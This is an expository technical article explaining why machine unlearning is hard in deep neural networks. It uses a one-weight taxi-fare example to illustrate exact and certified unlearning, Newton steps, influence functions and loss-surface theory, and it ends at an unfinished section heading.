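# Why unlearning is hard in deep neural networks: non-convex loss, model size, training randomness and path dependence

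## What unlearning asks of a trained network, and the four obstacles

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that some of its training data no longer influence it. Demand for it first came from privacy law. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have their personal data erased, and California and Canada have similar rules. Deleting a record from a database does not change a model that has already learned from it, and neural networks memorize some of their training data. Developers also want to remove the influence of examples that were mislabeled or planted by an attacker.

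Deleting the data and retraining from scratch always works, but it takes a lot of computation for a large network. Researchers therefore look for procedures that reach the same result with less computation, and they have found some for simple models. For deep neural networks, they usually name four obstacles: the training loss is non-convex, the models are large, training is random, and every update depends on the weights before it. A model small enough to work out by hand makes these terms concrete.

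### A model with one weight

Suppose a taxi company predicts fares by multiplying the distance by a single number, w. It has four past trips to learn from.

| Trip | Distance (km) | Fare (euros) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 4 |
| C | 1 | 1 |
| D | 2 | 6 |

This model has only one weight, w, while a neural network has millions, arranged in layers. The *loss* measures how wrong a prediction is. Here we can use half the squared error, ½(wx − y)², where x is the distance and y the fare. Training adjusts w to make the average loss small. The *gradient* is the slope of the loss as the weight changes, which here is x(wx − y). At w = 0 the gradient for trip D is 2 × (0 − 6) = −12, so raising w would lower the loss on that trip steeply. With many weights, the gradient is a list of slopes, one for each weight.

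Stochastic gradient descent, the usual way to train a network, takes small steps against the gradient. Each step uses only a few examples, a *mini-batch*:

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η · (1/|Bₜ|) · Σ ∇ℓᵢ(wₜ), summing over the examples i in Bₜ

Here wₜ stands for the weights after t updates, Bₜ for the next mini-batch, |Bₜ| for its size, and ∇ℓᵢ(wₜ) for the gradient of the loss on example i at the current weights. The learning rate η is a small constant that sets the step length. An *epoch* is one pass through all the training data.

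Training starts at w = 0, with η = 0.1 and mini-batches of two trips. If C and D come first, their average gradient is −6.5 and w rises to 0.65. A and B then have an average gradient of −3.875, and the epoch ends at w = 1.0375. If the two mini-batches are swapped, it ends at 1.0625. A random-number generator normally chooses the starting weights and the order of the data. The *seed* is the number that initializes the generator, and the same seed gives the same choices. A *checkpoint* is a saved copy of the weights, and often of the optimizer's state, at one point in training. For instance, the company could save the 0.65 after the first update and resume from there later.

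If training runs for many epochs with a slowly shrinking learning rate, then for any seed w settles at 2.4, where the average loss is lowest.

Real training runs are longer. *Deep Unlearn* (Cadet, Borovykh and colleagues, 2024) trains image classifiers with about 11 million weights, which is tiny compared with current language models. On one standard dataset of small photographs, training runs for 182 epochs on 42,500 images in mini-batches of 256, or roughly 30,000 updates.

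### What counts as having unlearned

Now the passenger on trip D asks the company to delete her data. Trip D is the *forget set*, and the other three trips are the *retain set*. The *original model*, trained on all four trips, has w = 2.4. The *retrained model*, trained from scratch on the retain set alone, has w = 2. Unlearning should change w from 2.4 to 2 with less computation than retraining.

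The retrained model still predicts a fare for trip D, although it predicts 4 euros and the passenger paid 6. The goal of unlearning is therefore to match the predictions of a model trained without the forgotten data. This doesn't require the model to predict badly on that data or to be unable to predict at all.

Randomness in training complicates the target of unlearning for a network, because retraining with another seed gives different weights. In *Machine Unlearning*, Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) therefore compare distributions of models. A procedure achieves *exact unlearning* if training on the full data and then unlearning gives the same distribution of models as training without the forget set. A mismatch between the weights of one unlearned model and one retrained model therefore does not show that unlearning failed. Another version of exactness fixes the seed and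 the order of the data in advance, and requires the unlearned model to have the same weights that retraining with those settings would give.

Retraining from scratch trivially satisfies the definition but isn't required. Sharded training also satisfies it, by fitting separate models to separate parts of the data so that a deletion affects only one of them.

*Approximate unlearning* gives up an exact match with the retrained model for speed. It starts from the original weights and alters them by some fast process, such as a few more epochs on the retain set, to come close to the retrained model. Such methods generally don't guarantee how close they come, so researchers have to test the result. A common test is membership inference, in which an attacker uses a model's outputs, often its loss on an example, to guess whether that example was in the training data. The model passes if the attacker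 does no better than chance on the forget set, though a stronger attack might still succeed.

*Certified unlearning* is approximate unlearning with a proof attached. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, write A for the random training algorithm, D for the training data, x for the example to remove and M for the removal procedure. They require, for every set T of possible models, that

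P[M(A(D), D, x) ∈ T] ≤ e^ε · P[A(D∖x) ∈ T] + δ

P[A(D∖x) ∈ T] ≤ e^ε · P[M(A(D), D, x) ∈ T] + δ

For any property an observer might check, the final model must be almost equally likely to have it after unlearning and after retraining. The two probabilities may differ by a factor of at most e^ε, plus a small allowance δ for cases where that bound fails. Suppose retraining produces a model in T 20% of the time. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.00001, unlearning must then produce one between about 18.1% and 22.1% of the time. Setting both ε and δ to zero gives exact unlearning.

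Unlearned weights can be close to the retrained ones and still reveal the deleted example, so closeness alone isn't enough. Guo and colleagues show this with a linear regression in which each training example has its own weight, which stays at exactly zero if the example is missing. If a removal procedure leaves that weight at 0.001, the model is very close to the retrained one, but anyone who inspects the weight can tell that the example was there. Their method adds random noise during training to hide such remainders.

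The inequality comes from differential privacy, a guarantee that limits how much any single example can affect a model. In *Teaching Machines to Unlearn*, Choquette-Choo, Chandrasekaran and Papernot (2020) prefer the strict definition. They argue that non-experts will find the relaxed guarantee hard to grasp and that it may not meet every legal requirement.

### Two lists of obstacles

The taxi company doesn't need to train. The best w is the sum of distance times fare divided by the sum of squared distances, so the company can subtract trip D's terms from both sums and get 12/6 = 2. Deep networks have no such formula. Cadet and colleagues give four reasons why unlearning is harder in these networks.

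The loss is non-convex. A loss is *convex* if the straight line between any two points on its graph never runs below the graph, as with the taxi loss, which is a simple bowl. Replacing w with a product of two weights, u · v, turns the model into a very small two-layer network in which every pair with u · v = 2.4 is equally good. The pairs (1, 2.4) and (−1, −2.4) both have an average loss of 0.55, but the loss at their midpoint, (0, 0), is 7.75. A method that assumes a single bowl cannot determine which of the good pairs retraining would have reached. Early work on unlearning dealt mostly with linear models and relied on convexity. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2024) warn in their survey *Machine Unlearning* that the usual formulas for estimating an example's influence can become unstable without convexity.

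Because the models are large, retraining them takes a lot of compute, and so do many of the proposed shortcuts. Some shortcuts use the *Hessian*, the matrix of second derivatives that describes the curvature of the loss. For a model with 11 million weights, it has about 120 trillion entries. According to *Descend or Rewind?* (2025), the vast majority of certified methods need either the Hessian (or products with it) or the gradient over the full dataset, and neither is feasible for large-scale models.

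Training is random. The seed determines the starting weights and the mini-batches, so two runs on the same data with different seeds give different networks. If an unlearned network differs from a retrained one, the difference may come from the forget set's remaining influence or from chance.

Every update depends on the earlier ones, because the update rule computes the gradient at wₜ, which already reflects all the earlier mini-batches. In the epoch where C and D came first, the first update took w to 0.65. Without trip D it would have reached only 0.1, so trip D contributed 0.55. If the company had recorded this contribution and now subtracted it from the final 1.0375, it would get 0.4875, but an epoch without trip D ends at 0.625. The subtraction removes too much because the higher weight made the next gradient smaller, so the update from A and B had already undone part of trip D's effect.

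Bourtoule and colleagues had drawn up a list of four five years earlier, and it overlaps with this one only in part.

| 2024 list | 2019 list |
| --- | --- |
| Non-convex loss | Partly, under "stochasticity in learning": many different sets of weights fit the data |
| Size of the model | No item of its own |
| Randomness from the seed and mini-batches | "Stochasticity in training", including the unpredictable timing of parallel computation |
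| Each update depends on earlier weights | "Training is incremental" |
| No item of its own | Little knowledge of how each example affects the weights |

Wang and colleagues also include randomness and incremental training in their list. Their remaining item is "catastrophic unlearning", a sharp loss of accuracy after a deletion, which is more a description of failure than a cause of it.

Choquette-Choo and colleagues, who also co-authored the 2019 paper, explain that erasing an example's contribution requires calculating it first, and that randomness and dependence on the order of the data make that calculation hard. On their account, the lack of knowledge about each example's influence also follows from other items on the list.

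Model size seems better described as a reason for wanting unlearning than as an obstacle to it. The 2019 paper discusses the time and compute needed for retraining at length, and treats them this way. If retraining took almost no time or compute, nobody would need a shortcut, and the other three obstacles would stop mattering in practice.

The 2019 list also contains an error. Under "stochasticity in learning", Bourtoule and colleagues write that stochastic gradient descent can converge to one of many local minima "for any convex loss function". This should be "non-convex", since the taxi loss is convex and has exactly one minimum. The error remains in the version for the 42nd IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, which published the paper in 2021. Some convex losses do have many minima. If the taxi model used u + v in place of w, every pair summing to 2.4 would minimize the loss, but those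 pairs would form a single line with no higher loss between them.

The newer list is best read as a summary of what people in the field believe. Cadet and colleagues support the non-convexity item with a single reference, *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks* by Choromanska, Henaff and colleagues (2015), which is about training networks, not unlearning. They give no references for the other three items. Their experiments compare 18 unlearning methods and were not designed to measure how much of the difficulty each obstacle causes.

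### Pulling the obstacles apart

A deep network has all four properties at once, and they interact. In the taxi example, the seed and the order of the trips affect the result after one epoch but not in the long run, because the loss has only one minimum. With many minima, an early difference can last. So when an unlearning method fails on a real network, we can't tell from the failure alone which obstacle caused it, and the obstacles need different remedies. For example, recording the seed and the order of the data removes most of the randomness but doesn't reduce the computation. Faster ways to approximate the Hessian do reduce it, but the loss is still non-convex.

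"Size" covers two separate problems: the amount of computation required and *overparameterization*, which means having more weights than the training data can pin down. More computing power would not help with the second. Block, Mokhtari and Shakkottai (2025) point out in *Machine Unlearning under Overparameterization* that an overparameterized original model may already fit the retain set perfectly. Its loss there is then as low as it can go and the gradient is zero, so further training on the retain set changes nothing. Success also can't be defined as "lowest loss on the retain set", because the original model meets that standard before any unlearning.

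People may likewise blame non-convexity for problems it doesn't cause. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) proves a result about overparameterized linear regression, where the squared loss is convex. If models trained on the same data in different orders go through the same unlearning steps, their predictions can diverge exponentially as the number of steps grows.

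A theorem of this kind removes one obstacle by assumption and shows how much difficulty is left. An experimenter can do something similar by changing only the seed, or only the data order, and keeping the rest of training fixed. Working systems that save checkpoints or add noise instead show what it takes to get around an obstacle that is still there.

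## Deleting data with one Newton step

The taxi company could delete trip D by subtracting its terms from two sums, because a formula gives the best weight. Many models, such as logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, have a convex loss but no such formula. For these models, a single update called the Newton step moves the weights very close to where retraining would put them.

### The step on a convex loss

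Let L be the total loss on the retain set, w* the original weights and H the Hessian of L at w*. Close to w*, the gradient changes roughly in a straight line:

∇L(w) ≈ ∇L(w*) + H(w − w*)

At the retrained weights the gradient is zero. Setting the right-hand side to zero and solving for w gives the Newton step:

w⁻ = w* − H⁻¹∇L(w*)

With a single weight, a Newton step divides the slope by the curvature and moves the weight that far downhill. The slope takes little computation because the original model sits at the minimum of the loss over all the data. The gradients on the retain set and the forget set cancel out there, so computing the gradient on the smaller set is enough.

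Suppose the company has three trips, with distances and fares (1, 2), (2, 3) and (3, 7), and adds a penalty of ½w² to the total loss to keep the weight small. Statisticians call this ridge regression, and in neural networks the same kind of penalty is called weight decay. The gradient over all three trips is 15w − 29, so the original weight is 29/15, or about 1.933. The third passenger then asks for deletion. The gradient over the other two trips is 6w − 8, which equals 3.6 at the original weight, and the curvature is 6. The Newton step gives 29/15 − 3.6/6 = 4/3. Retraining on those two trips means solving 6w = 8, which also gives 4/3.

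The match is exact because the squared loss has the same curvature everywhere. The curvature of the logistic loss changes with the weights, so there the step lands slightly off. Guo and colleagues measure the error by the gradient that remains after the step, which would be zero at the retrained model. For one deletion among n examples, they prove that its length is at most

4γC² / (λ²(n − 1))

where C limits the gradient of any single example, γ limits how fast the curvature can change, and λ is the strength of the penalty. For logistic regression on inputs of length at most 1, this comes to 1/(λ²(n − 1)). More data shrinks the bound, while halving the penalty quadruples it.

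Guo and colleagues add a random linear term, b · w, to the training loss, where b is a random vector. This noise hides the leftover gradient, whose direction depends on the deleted example. Suppose the deletion leaves a gradient u. The resulting weights are then exactly those that retraining would produce with b − u in place of b. If the noise is wide compared with u, the two vectors are almost equally likely, and an observer can't tell which one was used. The closeness of the two likelihoods determines ε and δ.

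This limits how large the leftover gradients from all deletions can become. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001, they may add up to about 23% of the noise's standard deviation. The algorithm keeps a running total of the bounds and retrains from scratch once the total exceeds the limit. On a classifier that tells handwritten 3s from 8s, a deletion took 0.04 seconds and training took 15.6 seconds. Deleting an oddly shaped digit added more to the total than deleting a typical one, because it had influenced the weights more.

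Guo and colleagues also applied the step to the last layer of a large image network. The other layers were trained on public data and stayed fixed, so deletions affected only a linear classifier. Making it able to handle more than 10,000 deletions before retraining lowered accuracy from 88.6% to 83.3%. To train the other layers on private data as well, Guo and colleagues use differential privacy, and they still apply the step only to the last layer. On photographs of house numbers, with ε at about 0.1, this reached 71.2% accuracy, compared with 22.7% for a network trained entirely with differential privacy. The step still works only on a linear model, and the paper lists non-convex losses as "unsupported".

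Having many weights makes deletion somewhat harder even when the loss is convex. *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (2025) shows that when weights are about as numerous as examples, removing even one example takes at least two Newton steps to keep the model predicting well. This problem is mild, since *On Optimization Complexity of Second-Order Certified Unlearning* (2026) proves, for a family of convex problems, that the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the precision required.

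### A loss with two minima

Non-convexity causes a different kind of error, which extra steps don't fix. Take a model with one weight and the loss

(w² − 1)² + 0.5w

where the first term comes from the retain set and the second from the forget example. The graph has two valleys, with their lowest points near −1.06 and 0.93, and a hump between them at about 0.127.

Training starts at w = 0.1 and takes small steps downhill. With the forget example included, the slope there is +0.104, so w falls and the original model settles near −1.06. Without that example, the slope is −0.396, so w rises and the retrained model settles at +1.

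At −1.06 the retain set's gradient is −0.5 and its curvature is about 9.42. The Newton step moves the weight by 0.053, to about −1.00, and a second step brings it closer to −1. The retain loss is zero at −1, but this is the wrong minimum. The loss, gradient and curvature are the same at +1, so no check of the loss surface around −1 would reveal the mistake. The forget example had its main effect at the start of training, when it determined which valley the weight would enter, and the Newton step corrects only the weight's position within that valley.

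How bad this is depends on the definition of unlearning. If the company has declared that training starts at 0.1, the procedure has failed. If the starting weight is instead random, with every value between −1 and 1 equally likely, training on all the data ends in the left valley 56.4% of the time, and retraining does so 50% of the time. A few Newton steps take each original model to the bottom of its own valley, so the unlearned models keep the 56.4% to 43.6% split. The unlearned and retrained distributions are close enough to satisfy the certified definition with ε of about 0.14 and δ = 0. Only the 6.4% of runs that start between 0 and 0.127 end in a different valley from the one that retraining from the same starting weight would have led to.

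So a non-convex loss doesn't by itself rule out a good certificate. Proving one this way, though, requires knowing how often the forget set changes which valley training ends in. That was easy to calculate here because the whole loss fits on one small graph, but nobody can do the same for a network with 11 million weights.

### Influence functions in deep networks

Influence functions are closely related to the Newton step, and researchers have tested them far more widely on deep networks. They come from 1970s statistics, and *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought them to machine learning as a way to trace a prediction back to the training examples behind it. The method estimates how the minimum would move if one example's weight in the loss were reduced slightly, then extrapolates to full removal.

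An influence function uses almost the same formula as the Newton step, but with the Hessian of all the data, including the example to remove. Guo and colleagues use both names for their update. In the ridge example, using the full Hessian means dividing 3.6 by 15 instead of 6, so the weight moves only to 1.693, 40% of the way. The gap is so large because the deleted trip supplied 9 of the 15 units of curvature. It is usually small when the deleted example is one among thousands. Influence functions also have an advantage, which *Rescaled Influence Functions* (2025) explains. Their estimates for single examples can be added together, while the Newton step needs a new Hessian inversion for every forget set.

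Koh and Liang acknowledged that the theory does not hold for non-convex models, but found the estimates useful. Their evidence for deep networks came from one with only 2,600 weights. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, tested many more networks. They removed training examples one at a time, retrained, and compared the actual change in a test example's loss with the estimated change.

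On a flower-classification network small enough to compute the Hessian exactly, the rank correlation was 0.97 with weight decay and 0.508 without it. Widening such a network from 8 units to 50 lowered the rank correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. On handwritten digits, the ordinary correlation was 0.95 for the network with 2,600 weights and 0.24 for ResNet-50, a standard image network with 50 layers. On ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training images, it was below 0.15. Weight decay didn't always help. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, three of the five networks did better without it on the test image with the highest loss.

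Landing in the wrong valley can't explain most of these results, because Basu and colleagues saved computation by starting their retraining from the original model's weights and running it for a small fraction of the original training time. In the two-valley example, this kind of retraining would also have ended at −1, in agreement with the Newton step. They attributed part of the error to the sharper curvature of deeper networks, which makes a straight-line approximation of the gradient less accurate. The ImageNet test was also noisy. When they trained the model for two more epochs without removing anything, the loss on one of the two test images changed by 0.679, which could easily hide the effect of removing one image. Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) re-examined the experiments in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* and questioned how researchers validate these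 estimates.

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, split the mismatch into five parts:

- Retraining from the original starting weights can reach a different minimum from retraining that continues from the trained weights.
- Many networks have a Hessian that has no inverse or curves downward in some directions. The usual fix is *damping*, which adds a positive constant to the curvature in every direction and so keeps the new weights close to the old ones.
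- Training usually stops before it reaches a minimum, so part of what retraining changes is just the effect of training for longer.
- The estimate extrapolates in a straight line.
- Solving for the step without building the full Hessian adds some numerical error.

The first three parts dominated in every network Bae and colleagues tested. In a small language model, early stopping mattered most. Non-convexity is therefore at most part of the explanation. Even the first part can arise without it. Bae and colleagues illustrate that part with a convex loss that has a line of minima, like the u + v model, where gradient descent stops at the point on the line nearest to its start.

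They then asked what the estimates do match. The answer is a quantity they call the proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF. It consists of the weights that minimize

(average mismatch with the original model's predictions) − (1/N)(loss on the removed example) + (λ/2)‖w − w*‖²

where N is the number of training examples and λ is the damping. In words, the model should get worse on the removed example while changing its other predictions and its weights as little as possible. This table gives the correlation between influence estimates and three versions of the truth, on handwritten digits:

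| Network | Retrained from the starting weights | Retrained from the trained weights | PBRF |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two hidden layers | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

Bae and colleagues removed only 20 examples per network, so the individual figures in the first two columns mean little. The values in the last column are all high. They conclude that influence functions accurately estimate a different quantity and aren't fragile.

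Estimating the PBRF is useful for finding mislabeled examples, but much less useful for deleting data. The PBRF keeps predictions close to those of the original model, which the forget set has already shaped, so even a perfect estimate of it would not give the retrained model. Unlearning methods based on influence functions, or on the Fisher information matrix as a substitute for the Hessian, also did poorly in the benchmark by Cadet and colleagues.

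Work on language models has mostly accepted the narrower question. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) treats the PBRF as its target, and *Steering by Influence* (2026) justifies its damped Hessian the same way. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested influence estimates on GPT-2-type models. They removed every sentence with a certain grammatical construction, or the sentences containing a certain fact, and retrained to confirm that the model had learned the property from those sentences. They then tested whether influence functions identified the same sentences in the full training data. On average the top-ranked sentences were relevant, but they didn't always contain the construction or the fact. This test is much easier than unlearning, which requires the new weights as well as a list of sentences that may have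 influenced the model.

Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, give a better reason to expect influence functions to be of some use in networks. Because training is random, they study how removing an example shifts the whole distribution of trained models. They prove that, under certain assumptions that don't include convexity, influence functions emerge from a more exact method that follows an example's effect through every update of a long training run. In the two-valley example, such an estimate would describe how the bottom of each valley shifts, but it would miss the 6.4% of runs in which the deletion changes which valley training ends in. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, avoid inverting the Hessian by sampling the loss around the trained weights. This works even when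 the Hessian has no inverse, but the samples still come from the neighborhood of the original model.

### Making the network linear in its weights

Another approach is to change the model so that the convex argument applies again. Golatkar, Achille and colleagues (2020), in *Mixed-Privacy Forgetting in Deep Networks*, split the training data in two. The *core data*, such as a public image collection, will never need deleting, and an ordinary network learns from it in the ordinary way. User data, which people may later withdraw, affects only a second set of weights, u:

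prediction(x) = f(x) + ∇f(x) · u

Here f is the core network, and ∇f(x) lists how its output for input x changes with each weight. The formula approximates the network's output after its weights change by u.

In the u · v taxi model, suppose the core weights are 1 and 2, and user data moves them by a and b. The model then multiplies the distance by (1 + a)(2 + b) = 2 + 2a + b + ab. The approximation drops the ab term, leaving an expression that is linear in a and b. The squared loss is therefore convex, and a small penalty on a and b leaves exactly one minimum. The network can still be a highly nonlinear function of the image.

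On this loss the Newton step is exact, as in the ridge example. ResNet-50 has too many weights to store its Hessian, so Golatkar and colleagues find the step by minimizing another quadratic loss with stochastic gradient descent. They add noise to the weights to cover the remaining error and prove a limit on how much information about the forget set survives. In tests, they deleted 10% of the user data in ten requests. Each request took two or three passes over the data, compared with 50 for retraining, making deletion 16 to 25 times faster. Accuracy was close to that of a normally trained network on several image datasets.

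The method can't delete an image from the core set, because that image shaped f through ordinary non-convex training. The approximation also has to be good enough for the task. A standard ResNet-50 approximated this way did only slightly better than a linear classifier on its last layer, until the researchers changed its activation functions. Adding 30% of an aircraft dataset to the core improved both accuracy and forgetting on that dataset, but few companies could promise never to delete 30% of their users' data. The limit on how much information can survive deletion also gets looser as the number of weights grows. Golatkar and colleagues describe efficient forgetting in ordinary, highly non-convex networks as unsolved.

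### Damping the step

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Certified Unlearning for Deep Neural Networks*, keep the ordinary network and change the step:

w⁻ = w* − (H + λI)⁻¹∇L(w*)

where λ is the damping and I the identity matrix, so that λ raises the curvature equally in every direction. The two-valley loss shows why this is needed. At w = 0.1 its curvature is −3.88, and a plain Newton step on the retain loss would move the weight to about 0, the top of the hump between the valleys. With λ = 10, the step goes downhill instead. Zhang and colleagues choose λ larger than the largest curvature of the loss in any direction, so the damped loss is convex around the original weights. They also force the weight vector to have length at most C during training.

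Under these conditions they prove that the distance between the updated weights and the retrained ones is at most

2C(MC + λ) / (λ + λ_min)

where M limits how fast the Hessian can change and λ_min is the smallest curvature in any direction, usually negative in a network. Gaussian noise on the updated weights then hides an error of up to this size. The certificate compares the result with a retrained model that has had the same noise added.

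Any two weight vectors of length at most C are at most 2C apart, but if λ_min is negative, the bound is always larger than 2C. It therefore gives a weaker guarantee than adding noise to the original model without any other change. The certificate comes entirely from the limit on the weights and the noise, with no contribution from the Newton step.

Measurements by Zhang and colleagues on CIFAR-10 fit this reading. As they raised λ from 0 to 10,000, the bound fell from 35,078 to 43.8, but the actual distance to the retrained model stayed between 26.2 and 26.5. At λ = 10,000, the step is so short that the weights hardly move, so 26.2 must be roughly the distance before any unlearning.

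A strict guarantee would also require so much noise that it would destroy the model. By Zhang and colleagues' formula, an error bound of 43.8 with ε = 1 and δ = 0.1 requires noise with a standard deviation of about 98 on every weight, while the length of the whole weight vector can't be more than about 22. In one set of experiments on handwritten digits, they instead use ε = 1,000. That allows probabilities to differ by a factor of e¹⁰⁰⁰, a number with 435 digits, so it rules out almost nothing. They also choose M and another constant by hand because they can't compute them for a real network, and they say this makes the stated level of certification imprecise.

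The procedure works better as a practical method. It was more than ten times faster than retraining, and on handwritten digits and house numbers it moved accuracy on the forget set most of the way from the original model's level to the retrained model's. On CIFAR-10, however, it barely changed that accuracy, which went from 88.0% to 87.8%, while the retrained model scored 82.7%.

Tighter algebra alone would not be enough, as the two-valley loss shows. The valleys at −1 and +1 are 2 apart, and hiding an error of that size with ε = 1 and δ = 0.1 takes noise with a standard deviation of about 4.5, more than twice the error. According to *SoK* (2026), a survey of the field, certified methods for non-convex models typically rely on noisy fine-tuning instead, which spreads the noise over many further training steps.

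## The loss surface of multilayer networks

A graph can show both minima of the two-valley loss, but nobody can graph the loss surface of a network with 11 million weights. Researchers instead use theory and repeated training runs to learn how many minima it has and how much they differ. *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks* (Choromanska, Henaff and colleagues, 2015), the only reference Cadet and colleagues give for non-convexity, addresses this question and tries to explain why non-convexity does so little harm to training. Small networks had a reputation for training unreliably in the 1980s and 1990s, but researchers with larger networks later noticed that repeated runs performed about equally well, even though the loss has many minima.

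### From a network to a spin glass

The theory covers networks of rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which pass on a positive input unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. Take a network with one input x and two such units in a hidden layer:

output = v₁ · ReLU(u₁x) + v₂ · ReLU(u₂x)

When both units are active, the output is u₁v₁x + u₂v₂x. Each term is the input multiplied by the weights along one path from input to output. An inactive unit removes its path from the sum. Deeper networks work the same way, with longer products and many more paths. A network with 100 inputs, two hidden layers of 50 units and one output has 7,550 weights and 250,000 paths.

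Choromanska and colleagues simplify this sum with four assumptions:

- Every path has its own input, an independent random number from a normal distribution. In the network just described, 2,500 paths actually share each input.
- Every path is active with the same probability, whatever the input. In a real network, the input determines which paths are active.
- Only a few of the weights are distinct, and every combination of them appears on about the same number of paths.
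- The squares of the weights have a fixed sum.

The number of distinct weights is called Λ. It is the Hth root of the number of paths, where H is the number of layers of weights. For the network with 250,000 paths and three layers of weights, Λ is 63. Apart from constants, the loss then becomes

L(w) = Λ^(−(H−1)/2) · Σ X(i₁, …, i_H) · w(i₁) ⋯ w(i_H)

The sum runs over every ordered choice of H weights from the Λ distinct ones, with repeats allowed, and each X is an independent random number. This formula gives the energy of a *spherical spin glass*, a physics model of a magnet whose atoms interact in random ways. No arrangement of the atoms satisfies every interaction, so the magnet has a huge number of states with lower energy than all their neighbors.

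Choromanska and colleagues apply theorems by Auffinger, Ben Arous and Černý that describe where these states lie when Λ is very large. The theorems concern *critical points*, where the gradient is zero. A critical point can be a minimum, a maximum or a saddle point, from which the loss falls in some directions and rises in others.

Above a certain loss, almost every critical point is a saddle point with many downward directions, so training can easily escape. The minima lie in a narrow band below that level, along with saddle points that have only a few downward directions. The lowest part of the band contains only minima, the next part also contains saddle points with one downward direction, and so on. For three layers of weights, the formulas give a band from −1.657Λ to −1.633Λ, so even a minimum at the top of the band is within about 1.5% of the lowest possible value.

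As the network grows, the number of minima above the band shrinks exponentially, while the number inside it grows exponentially. In a three-layer network, adding 1,000 to Λ multiplies the expected number of minima in the band by several hundred thousand.

These theorems describe where the minima are but not which ones training finds. Choromanska and colleagues conjecture that stochastic gradient descent ends in the band, and tested this on small networks. They shrank images of handwritten digits to 10 × 10 pixels and trained 1,000 networks at each of five sizes, with 25, 50, 100, 250 or 500 units in a single hidden layer. Each network started from different random weights and trained for 200 epochs. They also ran gradient descent from 1,000 random starting points on simulated spin glasses, with Λ between 25 and 500.

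In both experiments, small models often ended at poor minima, while the final losses of larger ones clustered more tightly, even after the researchers rescaled the losses to make the sizes comparable. For networks with up to 100 hidden units, they also computed the Hessian at the end of training and found that only about 1% of directions curved downward, so the runs had ended at minima or at saddle points very close to being minima. With one output for each digit, the largest network has about 55,000 weights, 200 times fewer than the image classifiers that Cadet and colleagues used.

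### What later work kept

The assumption about distinct weights is stronger than the evidence for it. Choromanska and colleagues cite findings that up to 95% of a large network's weights are redundant, which leaves at least 5%, but 63 distinct weights in the network of 7,550 are only 0.8%. Multiplying a symmetric random number by +1 or −1 doesn't change its distribution, so the labels also drop out of the formula and the simplified network has nothing to learn. Choromanska and colleagues acknowledge that some of their assumptions may be unrealistic.

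In *The Loss Surfaces of Neural Networks with General Activation Functions*, Baskerville, Keating and colleagues (2021) tested the assumption that paths switch on and off independently of the input. For each unit, they measured the share of inputs that activated it. If the assumption held, this share would be about the same for every unit, but it varied widely in networks trained to recognize digits.

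They also replaced the ReLU with other activation functions and found almost the same layered band, so the result is less likely to be specific to the ReLU. But the choice of activation function can strongly affect real training, so a theory whose predictions barely change with it must be leaving out something important. The model also implies that the curvatures in different directions follow a smooth semicircular distribution, whereas measured Hessians have a few curvatures far larger than the rest and a great many close to zero. Baskerville (2023), in the thesis *Random matrix theory and the loss surfaces of neural networks*, later found that random-matrix theory does describe real networks at a finer scale, in their local statistics.

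Some newer work avoids these assumptions by studying networks small enough to analyze directly. In *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape*, Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli (2026) use a "teacher" network with 17 ReLUs to label random inputs and train a "student" network to reproduce the labels. The student learns from unlimited data, so any remaining error comes from the loss surface, not a shortage of examples.

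A student with 17 units could copy the teacher perfectly, but it usually gets stuck with some units pointing in roughly the opposite direction from the teacher units they should match. The other units adjust to offset the error, which keeps the reversed units from turning around. The table gives the percentage of 10,000 runs that ended with each number of reversed units. Runs with zero reversed units reached the global minimum.

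| Student units | 0 reversed | 1 reversed | 2 reversed | 3 reversed | 4 reversed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 17 | 13.1 | 27.5 | 29.1 | 18.9 | 7.6 |
| 18 | 59.3 | 0 | 2.1 | 10.8 | 9.0 |
| 19 | 99.6 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0 |

One spare unit eliminates the minima with a single reversed unit, because the extra weights add a direction in which the loss falls. Minima with more reversed units remain, but they are rare with two spare units. When Huang and colleagues compared optimizers in a second set of runs, only 77.5% of the runs with 19 units reached the global minimum, so the size of the last jump is uncertain.

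The main conclusion of the 2015 paper also holds in this setting, since poor minima are common in small networks and rare in larger ones. But the losses fall on a few separate levels, one for each number of reversed units, whereas the spin glass has a continuous band.

### A good minimum can be the wrong one

If nearly all the minima that training finds are about equally good, it hardly matters to someone training a network which one a run reaches. Unlearning has a more specific target, the retrained model, and a low loss on the retain set isn't enough to identify it because a vast number of other models also have a low loss there.

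Models with the same average loss can still make different predictions. Two classifiers that each get 5% of test images wrong can disagree on up to 10% of them. Differences on single examples are even easier to miss. On a test set of 10,000 images, raising the loss on one image by 1 changes the average by only 0.0001, yet membership inference often relies on a single example's loss.

Choromanska and colleagues compared the losses of their 1,000 networks but not their predictions, so their experiment can't show how much the networks disagreed. One hint of disagreement is that the correlation between training loss and test loss fell from 0.76 with 25 hidden units to 0.41 with 500. Part of this drop may reflect the narrower range of losses in larger networks.

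As in the two-valley example, having many minima doesn't make unlearning much harder if a method only has to match the distribution of retrained models and the forget set rarely affects which minimum training reaches. We can't use the spin-glass model to find out how often that happens, because its formula has random numbers in place of training examples that could be deleted.

### Low-loss paths

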